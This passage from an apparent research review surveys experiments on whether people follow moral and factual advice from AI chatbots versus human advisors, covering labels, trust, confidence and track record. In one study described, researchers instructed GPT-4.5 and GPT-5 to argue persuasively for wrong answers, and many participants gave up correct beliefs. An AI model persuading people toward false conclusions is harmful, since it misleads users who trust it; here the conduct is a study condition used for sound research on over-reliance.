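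Hennig and Rebholz (2022), in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, planned to measure the shift directly by adding a first judgment. In their design, 720 people in the UK would judge the same ten dilemmas, see invented majority figures or none, and then judge the dilemmas again. In a follow-up planned for 389 people by Hennig, Rebholz and Hütter (2023), each participant would see all three kinds of information across the dilemmas. Even with this design, a changed answer would not prove that the person had sincerely changed their mind. Neither the 2022 data record nor the 2023 registration includes results. Other researchers have also compared answers before and after social influence.

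In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory asked people to rate decisions in trolley-like dilemmas alone, then again after seeing other people's ratings. They validated the task with 363 people and studied individual differences in another 346. People inclined towards outcome-based judgments conformed more often, and moved further, than people inclined towards rules. This fits the asymmetry, since the people who resist an outcome-based majority mostly start from rules.

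The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Are utilitarians more conformist?* (2022) raises the possibility that outcome-based reasoning offers a more definite route to an answer, so people who use it converge as people doing the same sum would. That would explain the result with less appeal to social influence. It would also be less flattering to people who reason from rules, who may hold firm because they have no calculation to check, as someone counting lives does.

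Other findings suggest that the asymmetry may not hold generally. In Russian experiments, participants conformed more to outcome-based majorities. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (reported in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, 2021) found that groups discussing dilemmas reached more outcome-based verdicts than individuals did. Discussion did not change people's own judgments, so some had agreed to a verdict they did not personally accept. Social pressure in these groups favoured outcomes, but it affected only what people said in the group.

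If reputation drives the asymmetry, it should weaken when the advisor is a machine. A chatbot that recommends pushing the stranger does not threaten anyone's standing with other people, and its user can accept the argument in private. Wolff's first experiment showed no sign of this weakening. For a typical participant and dilemma, the estimated rate of rule-based choices was 42% without advice. Rule-based advice raised it to 56% when it came from the AI and 57% when it came from the human expert. With outcome-based advice, the rate was 42% for the AI and 44% for the human expert. Reputation could still have played a role, because participants might have cared how their answers looked to the researchers.

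Part of this asymmetry may have nothing to do with morality. The analysis included the two remaining non-moral choices and coded one option in each as rule-based. On the scenic route question, 72% of people in each advice group chose that option, compared with 62% of those who received no advice, a difference that no moral rule explains. If the no-advice group was slightly less likely to choose the options coded as rule-based for some non-moral reason, the comparison would overstate the effect of rule-based advice and understate the effect of outcome-based advice.

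Outcome-based advice can change people's moral judgments in the right setting. *Robots in the moral loop* reports a field study of 62 military cadets, who each spent three months with either a robot or a human advisor before judging a dilemma that set civilian deaths against soldiers' deaths. When the advisor recommended minimising total casualties, 48% changed their judgment, with almost no difference between robot and human advisors. Of the 30 cadets who changed their judgment, 93% changed it again after later rule-based advice. Because these cadets had already shown that they were easy to persuade, the higher percentage is not evidence that rule-based advice was stronger.

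### Everyday dilemmas and opposing advice

Wolff's second experiment used twenty everyday dilemmas that set self-interest against helping someone else. It had 754 participants, some of whom took part in both halves. The human advice was the supposed majority view in an earlier survey. Without advice, an estimated 37% of choices were selfish. Altruistic advice lowered this to 31% when it came from the AI and about 27% when it came from people. Selfish advice raised it to about 50% when it came from the AI and about 47% when it came from people.

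Selfish advice from the AI moved people by 12 points, while altruistic advice moved them by only about 6. This doesn't fit well with the view that people accept moral advice mainly when it makes them look good. Participants followed altruistic advice more often than selfish advice, but most of them would have chosen the altruistic option anyway.

In the third experiment, 361 people saw advice from an AI and a human side by side. When both recommended the same option in a sacrificial dilemma, the odds of an outcome-based choice were about eight times as high after outcome-based advice as after rule-based advice. In everyday dilemmas, selfish advice from both advisors raised the odds of a selfish choice nearly sixfold compared with altruistic advice. Both estimates are very uncertain (the first could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 34 times), and the experiment had no group without advice.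 When the advisors disagreed, participants split almost evenly between them.

The fourth experiment most closely resembles the case of a user who has already half decided. Its 358 participants chose an option in each of four dilemmas, read advice for or against that choice, and then used a slider to show which option they would now choose. Wolff counted a participant as switching if their answer crossed the slider's midpoint. The table covers only cases in which the advice opposed the first choice.

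| Advice against the first choice | Switched after human advice | Switched after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 18 of 52 (35%) | 13 of 53 (25%) |
| Rule-based | 11 of 47 (23%) | 6 of 36 (17%) |
| Selfish | 10 of 95 (11%) | 10 of 92 (11%) |
| Outcome-based | 10 of 100 (10%) | 7 of 94 (7%) |
| All | 49 of 294 (17%) | 36 of 275 (13%) |

Most people kept their first answer, and the difference in influence between human and AI advisors was not statistically reliable. Advice to be altruistic or to respect a rule changed more minds than advice to be selfish or to maximise the total result. Wolff interprets this as a social correction, in which advice pulls people back towards what their culture approves of.

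The results for individual dilemmas support that interpretation less clearly. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, 10 of 31 people switched after rule-based advice, compared with 5 of 103 after outcome-based advice. In the other sacrificial dilemma, the rates were 13.5% and 13.2%. The asymmetry between rules and outcomes therefore comes from a single dilemma and a handful of people. Some asymmetry is also to be expected because only a minority first chose the selfish or outcome-based option in each of the four dilemmas, and a minority answer is more likely to be a slip or a close call that the person would reverse on a second try. Even when advice supported their first choice, an estimated 7% of people who had chosen selfishly changed their answer, compared with 3% of those who had chosen altruistically.

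Wolff also treats large gaps in the final slider ratings as evidence that people moved towards the advice without switching their choice, but the gaps do not show this because they mostly reflect where people began. When advice always opposes the first choice, everyone who receives outcome-based advice has just chosen the rule-based option.

The adoption share puts the four experiments on a common scale. Where participants received opposite recommendations about equally often, someone who ignored all advice would still match it half the time, so the adoption share is twice the matching rate minus one. A matching rate of 55% in the first experiment gives a share of about 0.10, and the everyday dilemmas in the second give about 0.15. In the fourth, the switch rate directly estimates the adoption share, again at about 0.15. Only the third experiment has a much higher share, nearly 0.3 when the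 advisors agreed. Two advisors may persuade better than one, but the share may also be higher because Wolff kept only people who could say which advisor had recommended what.

All four of these figures are below the 0.38 for ChatGPT in the 2022 trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, which counted only people who passed a similar check. Three are close to the pessimistic figure of 0.16 for everyone recruited to that experiment. About one person in seven therefore probably adopts the recommendation when given brief advice on an imaginary dilemma, and estimates of a third or more probably apply mainly to people who were paying close attention.

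## Source credibility and the AI label

Judges usually know who is advising them. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) restates the classic prediction that people use an advisor's credibility as a cue, and so move further towards someone who seems competent and trustworthy. In Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, judges gave more weight to advisors whom the experimenters had described as good, which supports this prediction. If people distrust machines on moral matters, they should give a chatbot's advice less weight than the same words from a person.

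Researchers usually test the effect of an AI label by changing only the label and keeping the advice the same. In the ChatGPT trolley experiment, for example, some participants believed that a "moral advisor" had written ChatGPT's advice. Any difference in response then comes from what participants believe about the source.

### Do people distrust algorithms?

Research from before chatbots is mixed on whether people prefer advice from an algorithm or a person. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2021) summarise both sides in *Zombies in the Loop?* In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion". People lost confidence in an algorithm more readily than they should have after seeing it make mistakes, and preferred a human advisor even when they had watched the algorithm do better. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, "algorithm appreciation". When their participants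 revised their own estimates on various questions, including romantic matches, they gave more weight to an algorithm's estimate than to another person's.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 study also followed the algorithm more than the human until they saw it err. This kind of aversion is a reaction to visible mistakes. Mistakes in moral advice are seldom visible, because people who dislike the advice cannot easily show that it was wrong, so this aversion may be rarer on moral questions.

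A separate objection does not depend on mistakes. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people do not want machines to make moral decisions at all. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, attribute this to the perception that AI has no inner experience. But Bigman and Gray's finding is about who should decide, and an advisor leaves the decision to the judge. Krügel and colleagues note that people who prefer a human decision-maker may still accept a machine's advice.

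### What people say about AI moral advisors

When researchers ask directly, people say they trust AI moral advisors less than human ones. Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding. They gave their own judgment, read a recommendation from either a human expert or an AI advisor, and rated the advisor. They trusted the AI less, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and would place more blame on someone who followed its advice.

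Trust also depended on whether the advice was based on outcomes or rules. Participants trusted rule-based advisors more in dilemmas like the bridge case, where one person's death is the means of saving the others, but trusted outcome-based advisors more in dilemmas like the switch case, where the death is a side effect. Most participants favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases, so they may have trusted outcome-based advisors more there because they agreed with them. Once Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, participants trusted rule-based advisors more in both kinds of dilemma.

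In this first study, the penalty for outcome-based advice was not reliably different for AI and human advisors (p = 0.059). But participants in the research also expected AI to favour outcomes. Even before an AI advisor gives any advice, people therefore expect it to use the kind of reasoning they trust least in cases like the bridge.

People trust moral advisors less when they are labeled as AI, but disagreeing with the advice reduces trust far more. The size of each effect can be roughly estimated from the published test statistics, after setting aside the variation that other factors explain. In the side-effect dilemmas, the label accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in trust, and agreement with the advice accounts for about 17%. In the other dilemmas, the figures are about 1% and 24%.

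#### Blind comparisons

The distrust does not seem to come from reading bad advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas and scored GPT-4o above Appiah on almost every measure. In an earlier comparison, 501 US adults rated an older model's moral explanations as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than those of other participants. The raters did not know which advice came from AI.

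Ordinary readers in such comparisons might miss flaws that a specialist would catch. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, therefore recruited academics and clergy as well as business students and online participants. They used 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column, all published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. Ratings of the AI's and Appiah's advice on a seven-point usefulness scale did not differ detectably. When participants had to choose, they picked the AI's advice 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but because only 11 of them made this choice, the result shows little more than that they had no strong preference for Appiah.

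These ratings measure how good the advice seems to a reader, not whether it is right. The researchers also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would not reveal which advice came from the model. Terwiesch told Scientific American that the model "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". This makes the comparison of content fair, but a user who asks a chatbot for moral advice will not normally get a reply written like a professional ethicist's.

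#### Adding the label

Meincke and colleagues then tested how knowing the source affects which advice people prefer. They randomly assigned 642 people to three groups, and each person saw five of the dilemmas. The first group saw no advice and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. The second group read both pieces of advice with the sources labeled and chose the more useful one. The third group did the same without knowing the sources.

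| Condition | Chose the AI |
|---|---|
| Before seeing any advice | 27.4% |
| After reading both, sources shown | 46.8% |
| After reading both, sources hidden | 53.7% |

Part of the rise from 27% to 47% may come from the change of question, as the researchers acknowledge, and not from people overcoming their distrust once they see how good the advice is. The first group chose between sources, while the second judged two texts. Someone could prefer to consult a human yet find the chatbot's answer more useful. The drop from 54% to 47% is better evidence about the label, because those two groups answered the same question about the same advice. Knowing the source lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points.

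In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading the advice. These dilemmas were less emotional than the rest (one was about moving unattended beach gear), and Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

Other label experiments also find a penalty, but they differ on whether it applies to the advice or only to its author. Participants in *Me vs. the machine?* read advice written by ChatGPT. Those who knew this rated it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic than did those who thought an online worker had written it, and they recommended giving it less weight. *People devalue generative AI’s competence but not its advice* found that knowing AI was involved lowered people's opinion of the author but not of the advice. Neither experiment used moral dilemmas specifically, and both relied on people's evaluations,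 although people can rate advice poorly and still act on it.

### What people do with the advice

#### Friends, strangers and convicts

The experiments in *Zombies in the Loop?* measured decisions instead of ratings. They took place in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the advisor was an unnamed algorithm. Participants imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. In one version, a recruiter has two applicants for a job. The stranger is the better candidate, but the recruiter feels an obligation to the friend. The advisor says that favouring the friend is either ethically acceptable or unacceptable. The instructions added that nobody would find out whether the recruiter followed the advice, which should limit any pressure to please the advisor.

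Across three experiments, Krügel and colleagues varied what participants knew about the advisor. They described the human advisor as either an impartial person or a convicted criminal, and the algorithm as imitating impartial people, imitating convicted criminals, or working on an unknown basis. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger), and the researchers counted a mark below 50 as a decision for the friend.

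| Advisor | Chose the friend after "acceptable" | Chose the friend after "unacceptable" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 43% | 23% | 20 |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 34% | 20% | 14 |
| Algorithm with unknown basis | 32% | 21% | 11 |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% | −1 |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% | 21 |

The gap corresponds to the adoption share. The classic prediction held well for human advisors, since an impartial person changed about a fifth of the decisions and a convict changed none. It failed for algorithms, since participants who learned that an algorithm imitated criminals followed it at least as much as those who learned that it imitated impartial people. The criminal connection did not put people off, but there is no reason to think it made the advice more attractive, because the difference between the two algorithms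 is within the range of chance.

The contrast between the convict and the algorithm that imitated convicts is unlikely to be due to chance. On the 100-point scale, advice from the algorithm moved people by about 17.5 points and advice from the convict by about 1.6, a difference of more than three standard errors. The design is a bigger concern. The researchers collected all the data for the algorithm before the data for the human convict, instead of assigning participants to an advisor at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. They also dropped about a fifth of all participants for failing a comprehension question that came after the advice. This is much less than the 59% dropped in the later trolley experiment, but it raises the same concern.

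If people really do ignore a convict but not an algorithm that copies convicts, Krügel and colleagues suggest that they wanted relief from a hard decision, and that those who knew nothing about the algorithm's basis may have assumed it was trustworthy. The scenario gave them some grounds for this, because it introduced the algorithm as something that tells users whether favouring a friend is ethically acceptable. Participants may have supposed that nobody would build such a tool if it gave criminal advice. They may also have thought that an algorithm drawing on many convicts would be more sensible than any one of them. A sentence about training data is also easier to overlook than a convict giving a recruiter career-threatening advice.

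If people assume that someone has vetted a chatbot, a well-known brand might lead them to trust it even after they see a list of its training sources. If they overlook the training data, a more prominent warning about it could reduce their trust. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

#### ChatGPT and the expert in Japan

In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) tested the AI label with ChatGPT. For a comparison with no advice, he asked 111 people in Japan to answer both trolley dilemmas unaided. He then gave each of 1,814 others a single task with identically worded advice attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. About 113 people received each combination of task, source and direction of advice.

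Without advice, 50.5% of participants approved of diverting the trolley in the switch dilemma, and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger in the bridge dilemma. Advice from either source moved answers in the recommended direction in the switch dilemma, but the label made no clear difference in either dilemma. Neither source had a detectable effect in the bridge dilemma, which conflicts with the large effect that Krügel and colleagues found there in 2022.

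Ikeda suggests that logical arguments do little against the strong feelings that pushing someone provokes, perhaps especially in Japan. A simpler explanation may be that Ikeda's sample included inattentive people, which would weaken the effects. Krügel and colleagues analysed only people who could recall the advice and its source, while Ikeda reports no such exclusion. But inattention would not explain why advice still worked in the switch dilemma.

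The label may have mattered in one of Ikeda's non-moral tasks, in which participants chose between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year. Advice to take the smaller, immediate sum had a significant effect when it was attributed to an economics expert, but not when it was attributed to ChatGPT. Participants may have doubted a machine that told them to take less money. However, with groups of this size, one result can reach significance and another miss it even when there is no real difference between them.

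Ikeda also measured participants' trust in AI, which did not predict whether ChatGPT's advice had changed their answer. "Fear of invalidity", the tendency to find decisions difficult and worry about getting them wrong, was a better predictor. Each extra point on its seven-point scale raised the odds of a change by about 35% for ChatGPT's advice and 27% for the expert's. This seems to support the view that people rely on advice because they are unsure, whatever they think of its source.

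Ikeda's measure of change is poor, though. It counted an answer as changed if participants said, after reading the advice, that they would have chosen differently without it. Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment showed that people have little idea whether advice changed their own answer. Ikeda's result may therefore show that anxious people are more willing to admit being influenced, and it leaves open whether trust in AI makes people easier to influence.

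#### Everyday dilemmas and twelve countries

The first study by Landes and colleagues measured trust and influence in the same people. The 189 participants, all in the UK, read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that they could get $300 for it online. For each dilemma, GPT-4o wrote four sentences of altruistic advice and four of selfish advice. Each participant saw only one kind, and believed that it came either from ChatGPT or from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They then used a 100-point slider to mark what should be done.

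Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). They also rated him as more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic. Yet the two advisors influenced participants' own judgments about equally. With either advisor, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice.

The content of the advice affected the ratings much more than the label did. Participants gave an average reliability rating of 73.0 to advisors who recommended the altruistic option and 34.7 to those who recommended the selfish one. Most people consider a philosopher with a doctorate who recommends breaking a promise to an uncle less reliable than a chatbot that recommends keeping it.

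*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports similar results from a much larger experiment, with 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI, and the gap was wider when the advice was outcome-based. They still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was rule-based.

People can move towards an advisor they distrust even if trust matters. The classic prediction is that they would have moved further towards an advisor they trusted more. Even poor advisors had some influence in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. To count against the prediction, a study has to show that the more trusted human moved people no further than the AI did.

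### Why distrust makes so little difference

#### Small effects in small samples

The experiments could easily have missed a real difference. In the friend-or-stranger experiments, the gap was 20 percentage points for the impartial person and 14 for the algorithm that imitated impartial people. Each percentage is based on about 160 people, so the margin of error on that six-point difference is roughly 14 points either way. Krügel and colleagues had 633 participants for that comparison, but they would have needed about 7,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points.

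The study by Landes and colleagues has the same limitation. The two advisors' effects differed by about two points on the slider, but the data are compatible with a difference of up to 13 points in one direction or nine in the other. Since the advice moved people by only 13 to 15 points, the study cannot rule out that one advisor was twice as influential as the other.

The classic prediction may also imply only a small difference. In the older research, describing an advisor as good instead of poor raised the weight of advice by 0.16. That contrast is presumably much sharper than the 6.5-point difference in reliability between the philosopher and ChatGPT. If so, the AI label should lower the weight by only a few hundredths, which is too little for an experiment with a few hundred people to detect.

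Several results lean towards the human advisor. In both trolley experiments, a smaller share of participants adopted advice attributed to ChatGPT than advice attributed to a "moral advisor", and in Wolff's fourth experiment slightly more people switched after human advice than after AI advice. But Wolff's much larger first experiment found no human advantage. It is plausible that the AI label carries a small penalty or none, but a large penalty would probably have shown up by now.

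But sample size cannot explain the convict result, where dramatic information about credibility had a large effect for the human advisor and no visible effect for the algorithm.

#### Trust looks ahead

Ratings of trust and measures of influence also involve different judgments. Someone rating how far they trust an advisor has to think about advice they have not seen yet, while someone deciding whether to keep a promise about a laptop only needs to judge the advice in front of them.

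Myers and Everett's first study supports this explanation. Participants who agreed with a human advisor tended to expect further agreement on other moral problems. They were less confident of this when they agreed with an AI advisor, as if its good advice might have been a fluke. Someone who thinks this way can reasonably accept one recommendation from an AI and still rate the AI low on trustworthiness.

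The text can also matter more than the label. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that people considered advice from a licensed nurse more credible than advice from AI, but that whether the advice was intuitive mattered more than its source. Label experiments strengthen this tendency by using identical wording, which gives participants the same reasons and the same fluent prose whichever source they believe in. A friend and a chatbot would ordinarily write very different replies, so these experiments isolate one ingredient of credibility and do not show how people would respond to a real human advisor compared with a real AI.

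People may also see a chatbot as less caring than a person but better informed, and the two effects on its credibility could cancel out. In a comparison of India with OECD countries, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, participants in India had more trust in the abilities of human advisors, and those in OECD countries had more trust in the abilities of AI. Neither group showed much preference between the two sources when taking advice. The cancelling-out explanation fits the OECD result, but it fits Landes and colleagues' study less well, since their participants rated ChatGPT's moral advice as less reliable and followed it anyway.

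#### When the source does seem to matter

*A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind publication, offers contrary evidence. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They were less likely to agree with judgments they believed came from AI, whether or not AI had written them.

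Participants formed their own beliefs about the source instead of being assigned a label at random, so what looks like a label effect on agreement itself could be an effect of disagreement on beliefs about the source. People tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, and they may have expected AI to reason that way. A participant who disliked an argument about the number of lives saved might therefore have concluded that a machine wrote it.

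Attitudes to the source may matter more when people can compare advisors directly. In Wolff's third experiment, participants saw advice from an AI and a human side by side. They were more likely to follow the AI if they were more accepting of its advice and found it more useful, and more likely to follow the human if they felt similar to that person. The seven-point penalty in Meincke and colleagues' experiment also came from a side-by-side choice. When only one advisor is present, people can only choose whether to take its advice or do without.

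### Trust and the decision to ask

In all the label experiments, participants received advice they had not asked for. Outside the laboratory, people who distrust AI on moral questions can choose not to consult it. In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, people who had not seen advice preferred a human expert in almost three-quarters of cases. Trust could therefore strongly affect who asks a chatbot for moral guidance, even if it has little effect on how much the answer changes people's judgments.

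Research on religious users fits this possibility. *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI* (DeSteno, 2026) describes studies led by Helen Zheng and Liane Young. People with stronger religious belief or engagement were more likely to see chatbots as having moral authority and sought moral guidance from them more often. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for how much people seek moral advice from any source, so it does not just reflect a greater interest in moral questions.

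The result is a correlation, and DeSteno says the reasons for it remain unclear. It also concerns how often people ask, not how much weight they give the reply. The classic prediction implies that someone who grants a chatbot moral authority will move further towards its advice. An experiment could test this by giving religious and non-religious users the same advice and comparing their judgments before and after.

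Distrust of AI advisors may fade among people who ask them for advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants who had talked with an advisor live rated AI advisors as more trustworthy than human ones, the reverse of what Myers and Everett found with short written recommendations. Studies of trust in a hypothetical AI advisor may therefore describe people who have not used one better than they describe regular users.

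## Confidence and track record without an answer key

People who use a chatbot regularly can judge it by more than its label. They notice how sure it sounds, and they may remember how its earlier advice turned out. Psychologists have studied how people use both cues when taking advice, but the cues may work differently for moral advice because its mistakes are seldom visible.

### Why confidence persuades

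A judge who cannot check an answer can still look at how confident the advisor is. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, called this the confidence heuristic. In three experiments, they asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated chances roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor.

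Suppose two advisors predict that the same ten stocks will rise, and seven do. An advisor who gave each stock a 70% chance was perfectly calibrated, while one who gave each a 95% chance was overconfident. In the third experiment, an advisor's confidence affected how many correct predictions students thought the advisor had made. Students seem to have preferred the overconfident advisor partly because they misjudged the record.

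Using confidence as a clue to accuracy is often sensible, since people who are surer of an answer are often more likely to be right. But Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, note that this link can be weak or absent. Advisors can also easily exploit people's trust in confidence, because they lose nothing by sounding sure until somebody checks their advice.

### When judges find out

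Tenney and colleagues showed in 2007 and 2008 that overconfidence can backfire. They gave people hypothetical eyewitness testimony and then revealed an error in it. The error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less damage to a hesitant witness's.

Sah and colleagues tested this by asking 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with prizes for accuracy. Each had a fictional advisor who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. Confident advisors were on average 95% sure of their estimates, and unconfident ones were 30% sure. On the first five photographs, the advisor was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the correct weight each time.

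Participants gave their lowest rating, 2.23 out of 5, to the confident advisor who was always wrong, compared with 2.84 for the unconfident advisor who was always wrong. But the advisor's confidence did not reliably change how much weight participants gave the advice, which was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones. Feedback removed the advantage of sounding confident but did not clearly make it a disadvantage.

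A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants received feedback. The table shows the weight they gave to different kinds of advisor.

| | Confident | Unconfident | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| No feedback | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

With feedback, participants followed accuracy. Without it, they could not tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones, and gave confident advisors far more weight.

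A third group could buy feedback with their lottery tickets for the prize draw, but only 44% ever did. Among those with an unconfident advisor, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. An advisor's confidence therefore made people less likely to check whether it was justified. Something similar could easily happen with moral advice, since asking a friend for a second opinion takes effort and may be embarrassing.

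### How reputations form

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that judges form an opinion of an advisor quickly and then revise it unevenly. A good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. They relate this to the negativity effect, the tendency to give bad information more weight than good when forming an impression of someone. A bad mistake seems to reveal more about an advisor than good advice does, since good advice may be due to luck or an easy question.

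Judges in this research could sometimes recognise a poor advisor without seeing the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The judges were dating historical events, and each advisor gave a best guess and a range. An advisor who dated the US constitution to 1450 was obviously unreliable, and one whose range covered several centuries was obviously unsure.

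Moral advice sometimes contains comparable clues. A user may notice that a chatbot's advice is absurd or contradicts what it said the day before. But a mistaken verdict backed by a plausible argument has no such clues.

### The prediction for moral advice

Advisors are penalized for overconfidence and lose reputation only when judges discover their mistakes. Suppose a chatbot tells an employee, without hedging, that reporting a colleague who pads expense claims would be disloyal. The employee keeps quiet and nothing happens. Even if the advice was bad, the employee has no reason to think less of the chatbot or to consider it overconfident.

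If the older findings carry over, an AI advisor that sounds confident should influence moral judgments more than one that sounds hesitant, and it should keep that influence even if its advice is poor. Researchers have tested the effect of an AI advisor's track record more directly than that of its confidence.

### Assistants that were always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on advisors' track records, using questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the participant, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four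 discussions. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

#### With feedback

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. In the final discussion, 95% adopted the advisor's answer if the advisor had always been right before, and 61% did so if it had always been wrong. Students whose advisor had been wrong rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7.

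The contrast between that rating and the 61% is less striking because the final question was the one each participant had been least sure about. Their average confidence was 21%, so many might have changed their answer anyway. The researchers assumed that someone with no confidence would switch half the time and someone with complete confidence never would, which puts the expected rate at about 40%. On that assumption, the adoption share was about 0.35, meaning roughly a third of participants adopted the answer of an advisor that had been wrong all four times. The group had only 37 people, and nobody answered the question again without advice, so the assumed rate is untested.

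Still, any positive share is odd. When a question has two possible answers, an advisor that is always wrong is very useful, because the judge can choose the other answer. Participants who had fully learned the pattern would hardly ever have followed the advice.

#### Without feedback

The second experiment left out the feedback, and the advisor's track record stopped mattering. Participants followed the advice 89% of the time when the advisor had always been wrong and 90% of the time when it had always been right. Both rates were so high that there was little room for a difference to show.

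The third experiment dealt with this problem by ending with the question that each participant had answered correctly and most confidently. The researchers randomly assigned the 420 participants to receive feedback or not.

| Discussions with the AI | Followed, if it had always been right | Followed, if it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

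The difference in the second row could be due to chance, so there is no reason to think a bad record helped. But these participants were giving up correct answers that they were, on average, 95% confident in.

Even without feedback, participants were less likely to accept false answers than true ones during the first four discussions. They also gave the advisor that was always right a lower score for how often it said incorrect things. But resisting several false claims did not make them more likely to resist the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

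#### Trust that starts high

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and all participants received feedback. In the final discussion, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, which did not differ reliably. This is surprising because older research on human advice predicts that a better record makes an advisor more persuasive. The human advisors may have gained little from a good record because they often could not explain why the answer they had to defend was correct.

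GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with in the first discussion. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisors and that this trust mostly falls, if it changes at all. This fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's asymmetry, although an advisor that persuades 83% of people at the start has little room to gain trust.

These results support the prediction for moral advice only indirectly. The researchers say it is unclear whether the findings would carry over to ethics, where people hold strong views that matter to their identity. Even without an answer key, someone who is certain that torture is wrong may well treat a chatbot's defence of it as proof that the chatbot is a bad advisor.

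### Absurd advice before a moral dilemma

The closest test with moral questions is the second study by Landes and colleagues, which had 490 participants in the UK. It ran as follows:

1. Participants judged one of two everyday dilemmas, about selling a laptop or a used car, along with five others that served as filler.
2. They put two questions of their own to "AdviceAI", which they believed was an experimental system that the researchers were still adjusting. It was really GPT-4o, with instructions to be either very useful or useless.
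3. They read its advice on one of the filler dilemmas.
4. They saw the first dilemma again, now with sensible-looking advice in favour of either the altruistic or the selfish option, and judged it a second time.

The useless advice was easy to recognize. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, AdviceAI suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. After two such answers, participants rated the quality of its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, while those with the useful version rated it at 38. This difference is very large (d = 3.44, where psychologists usually count 0.8 as large).

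Whether the AI had earlier given useful or absurd answers made no detectable difference to its influence on the dilemma. Selfish advice moved people's answers by an estimated 18 points on the 100-point scale in both cases. Altruistic advice moved them about 6 points the other way if the AI had been useful, and about 11 if it had been absurd. The gap between the two kinds of advice was 24 points after useful answers and 29 after absurd ones. Allowing for the margin of error, the absurd answers could have reduced the gap by at most about five points, or a fifth. This limit makes the study much better evidence that a bad record had little effect than a statistically non-significant result alone would be.

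Participants' ratings show that they recognised the earlier advice as terrible without any answer key, yet the advice still influenced them. A lack of feedback therefore cannot explain this result, contrary to the prediction that people would keep following a poor moral advisor because they would not find out that it was poor.

#### Was the last piece of advice simply good?

A more favourable interpretation is that participants found the final advice reasonable and changed their minds accordingly, since a foolish advisor can still make a good point. The ratings are consistent with this. After the final advice, participants who had used the absurd version rated AdviceAI's quality at 0.6, up from −33. Given Yaniv and Kleinberger's asymmetry, one would not expect a bad reputation to recover so quickly.

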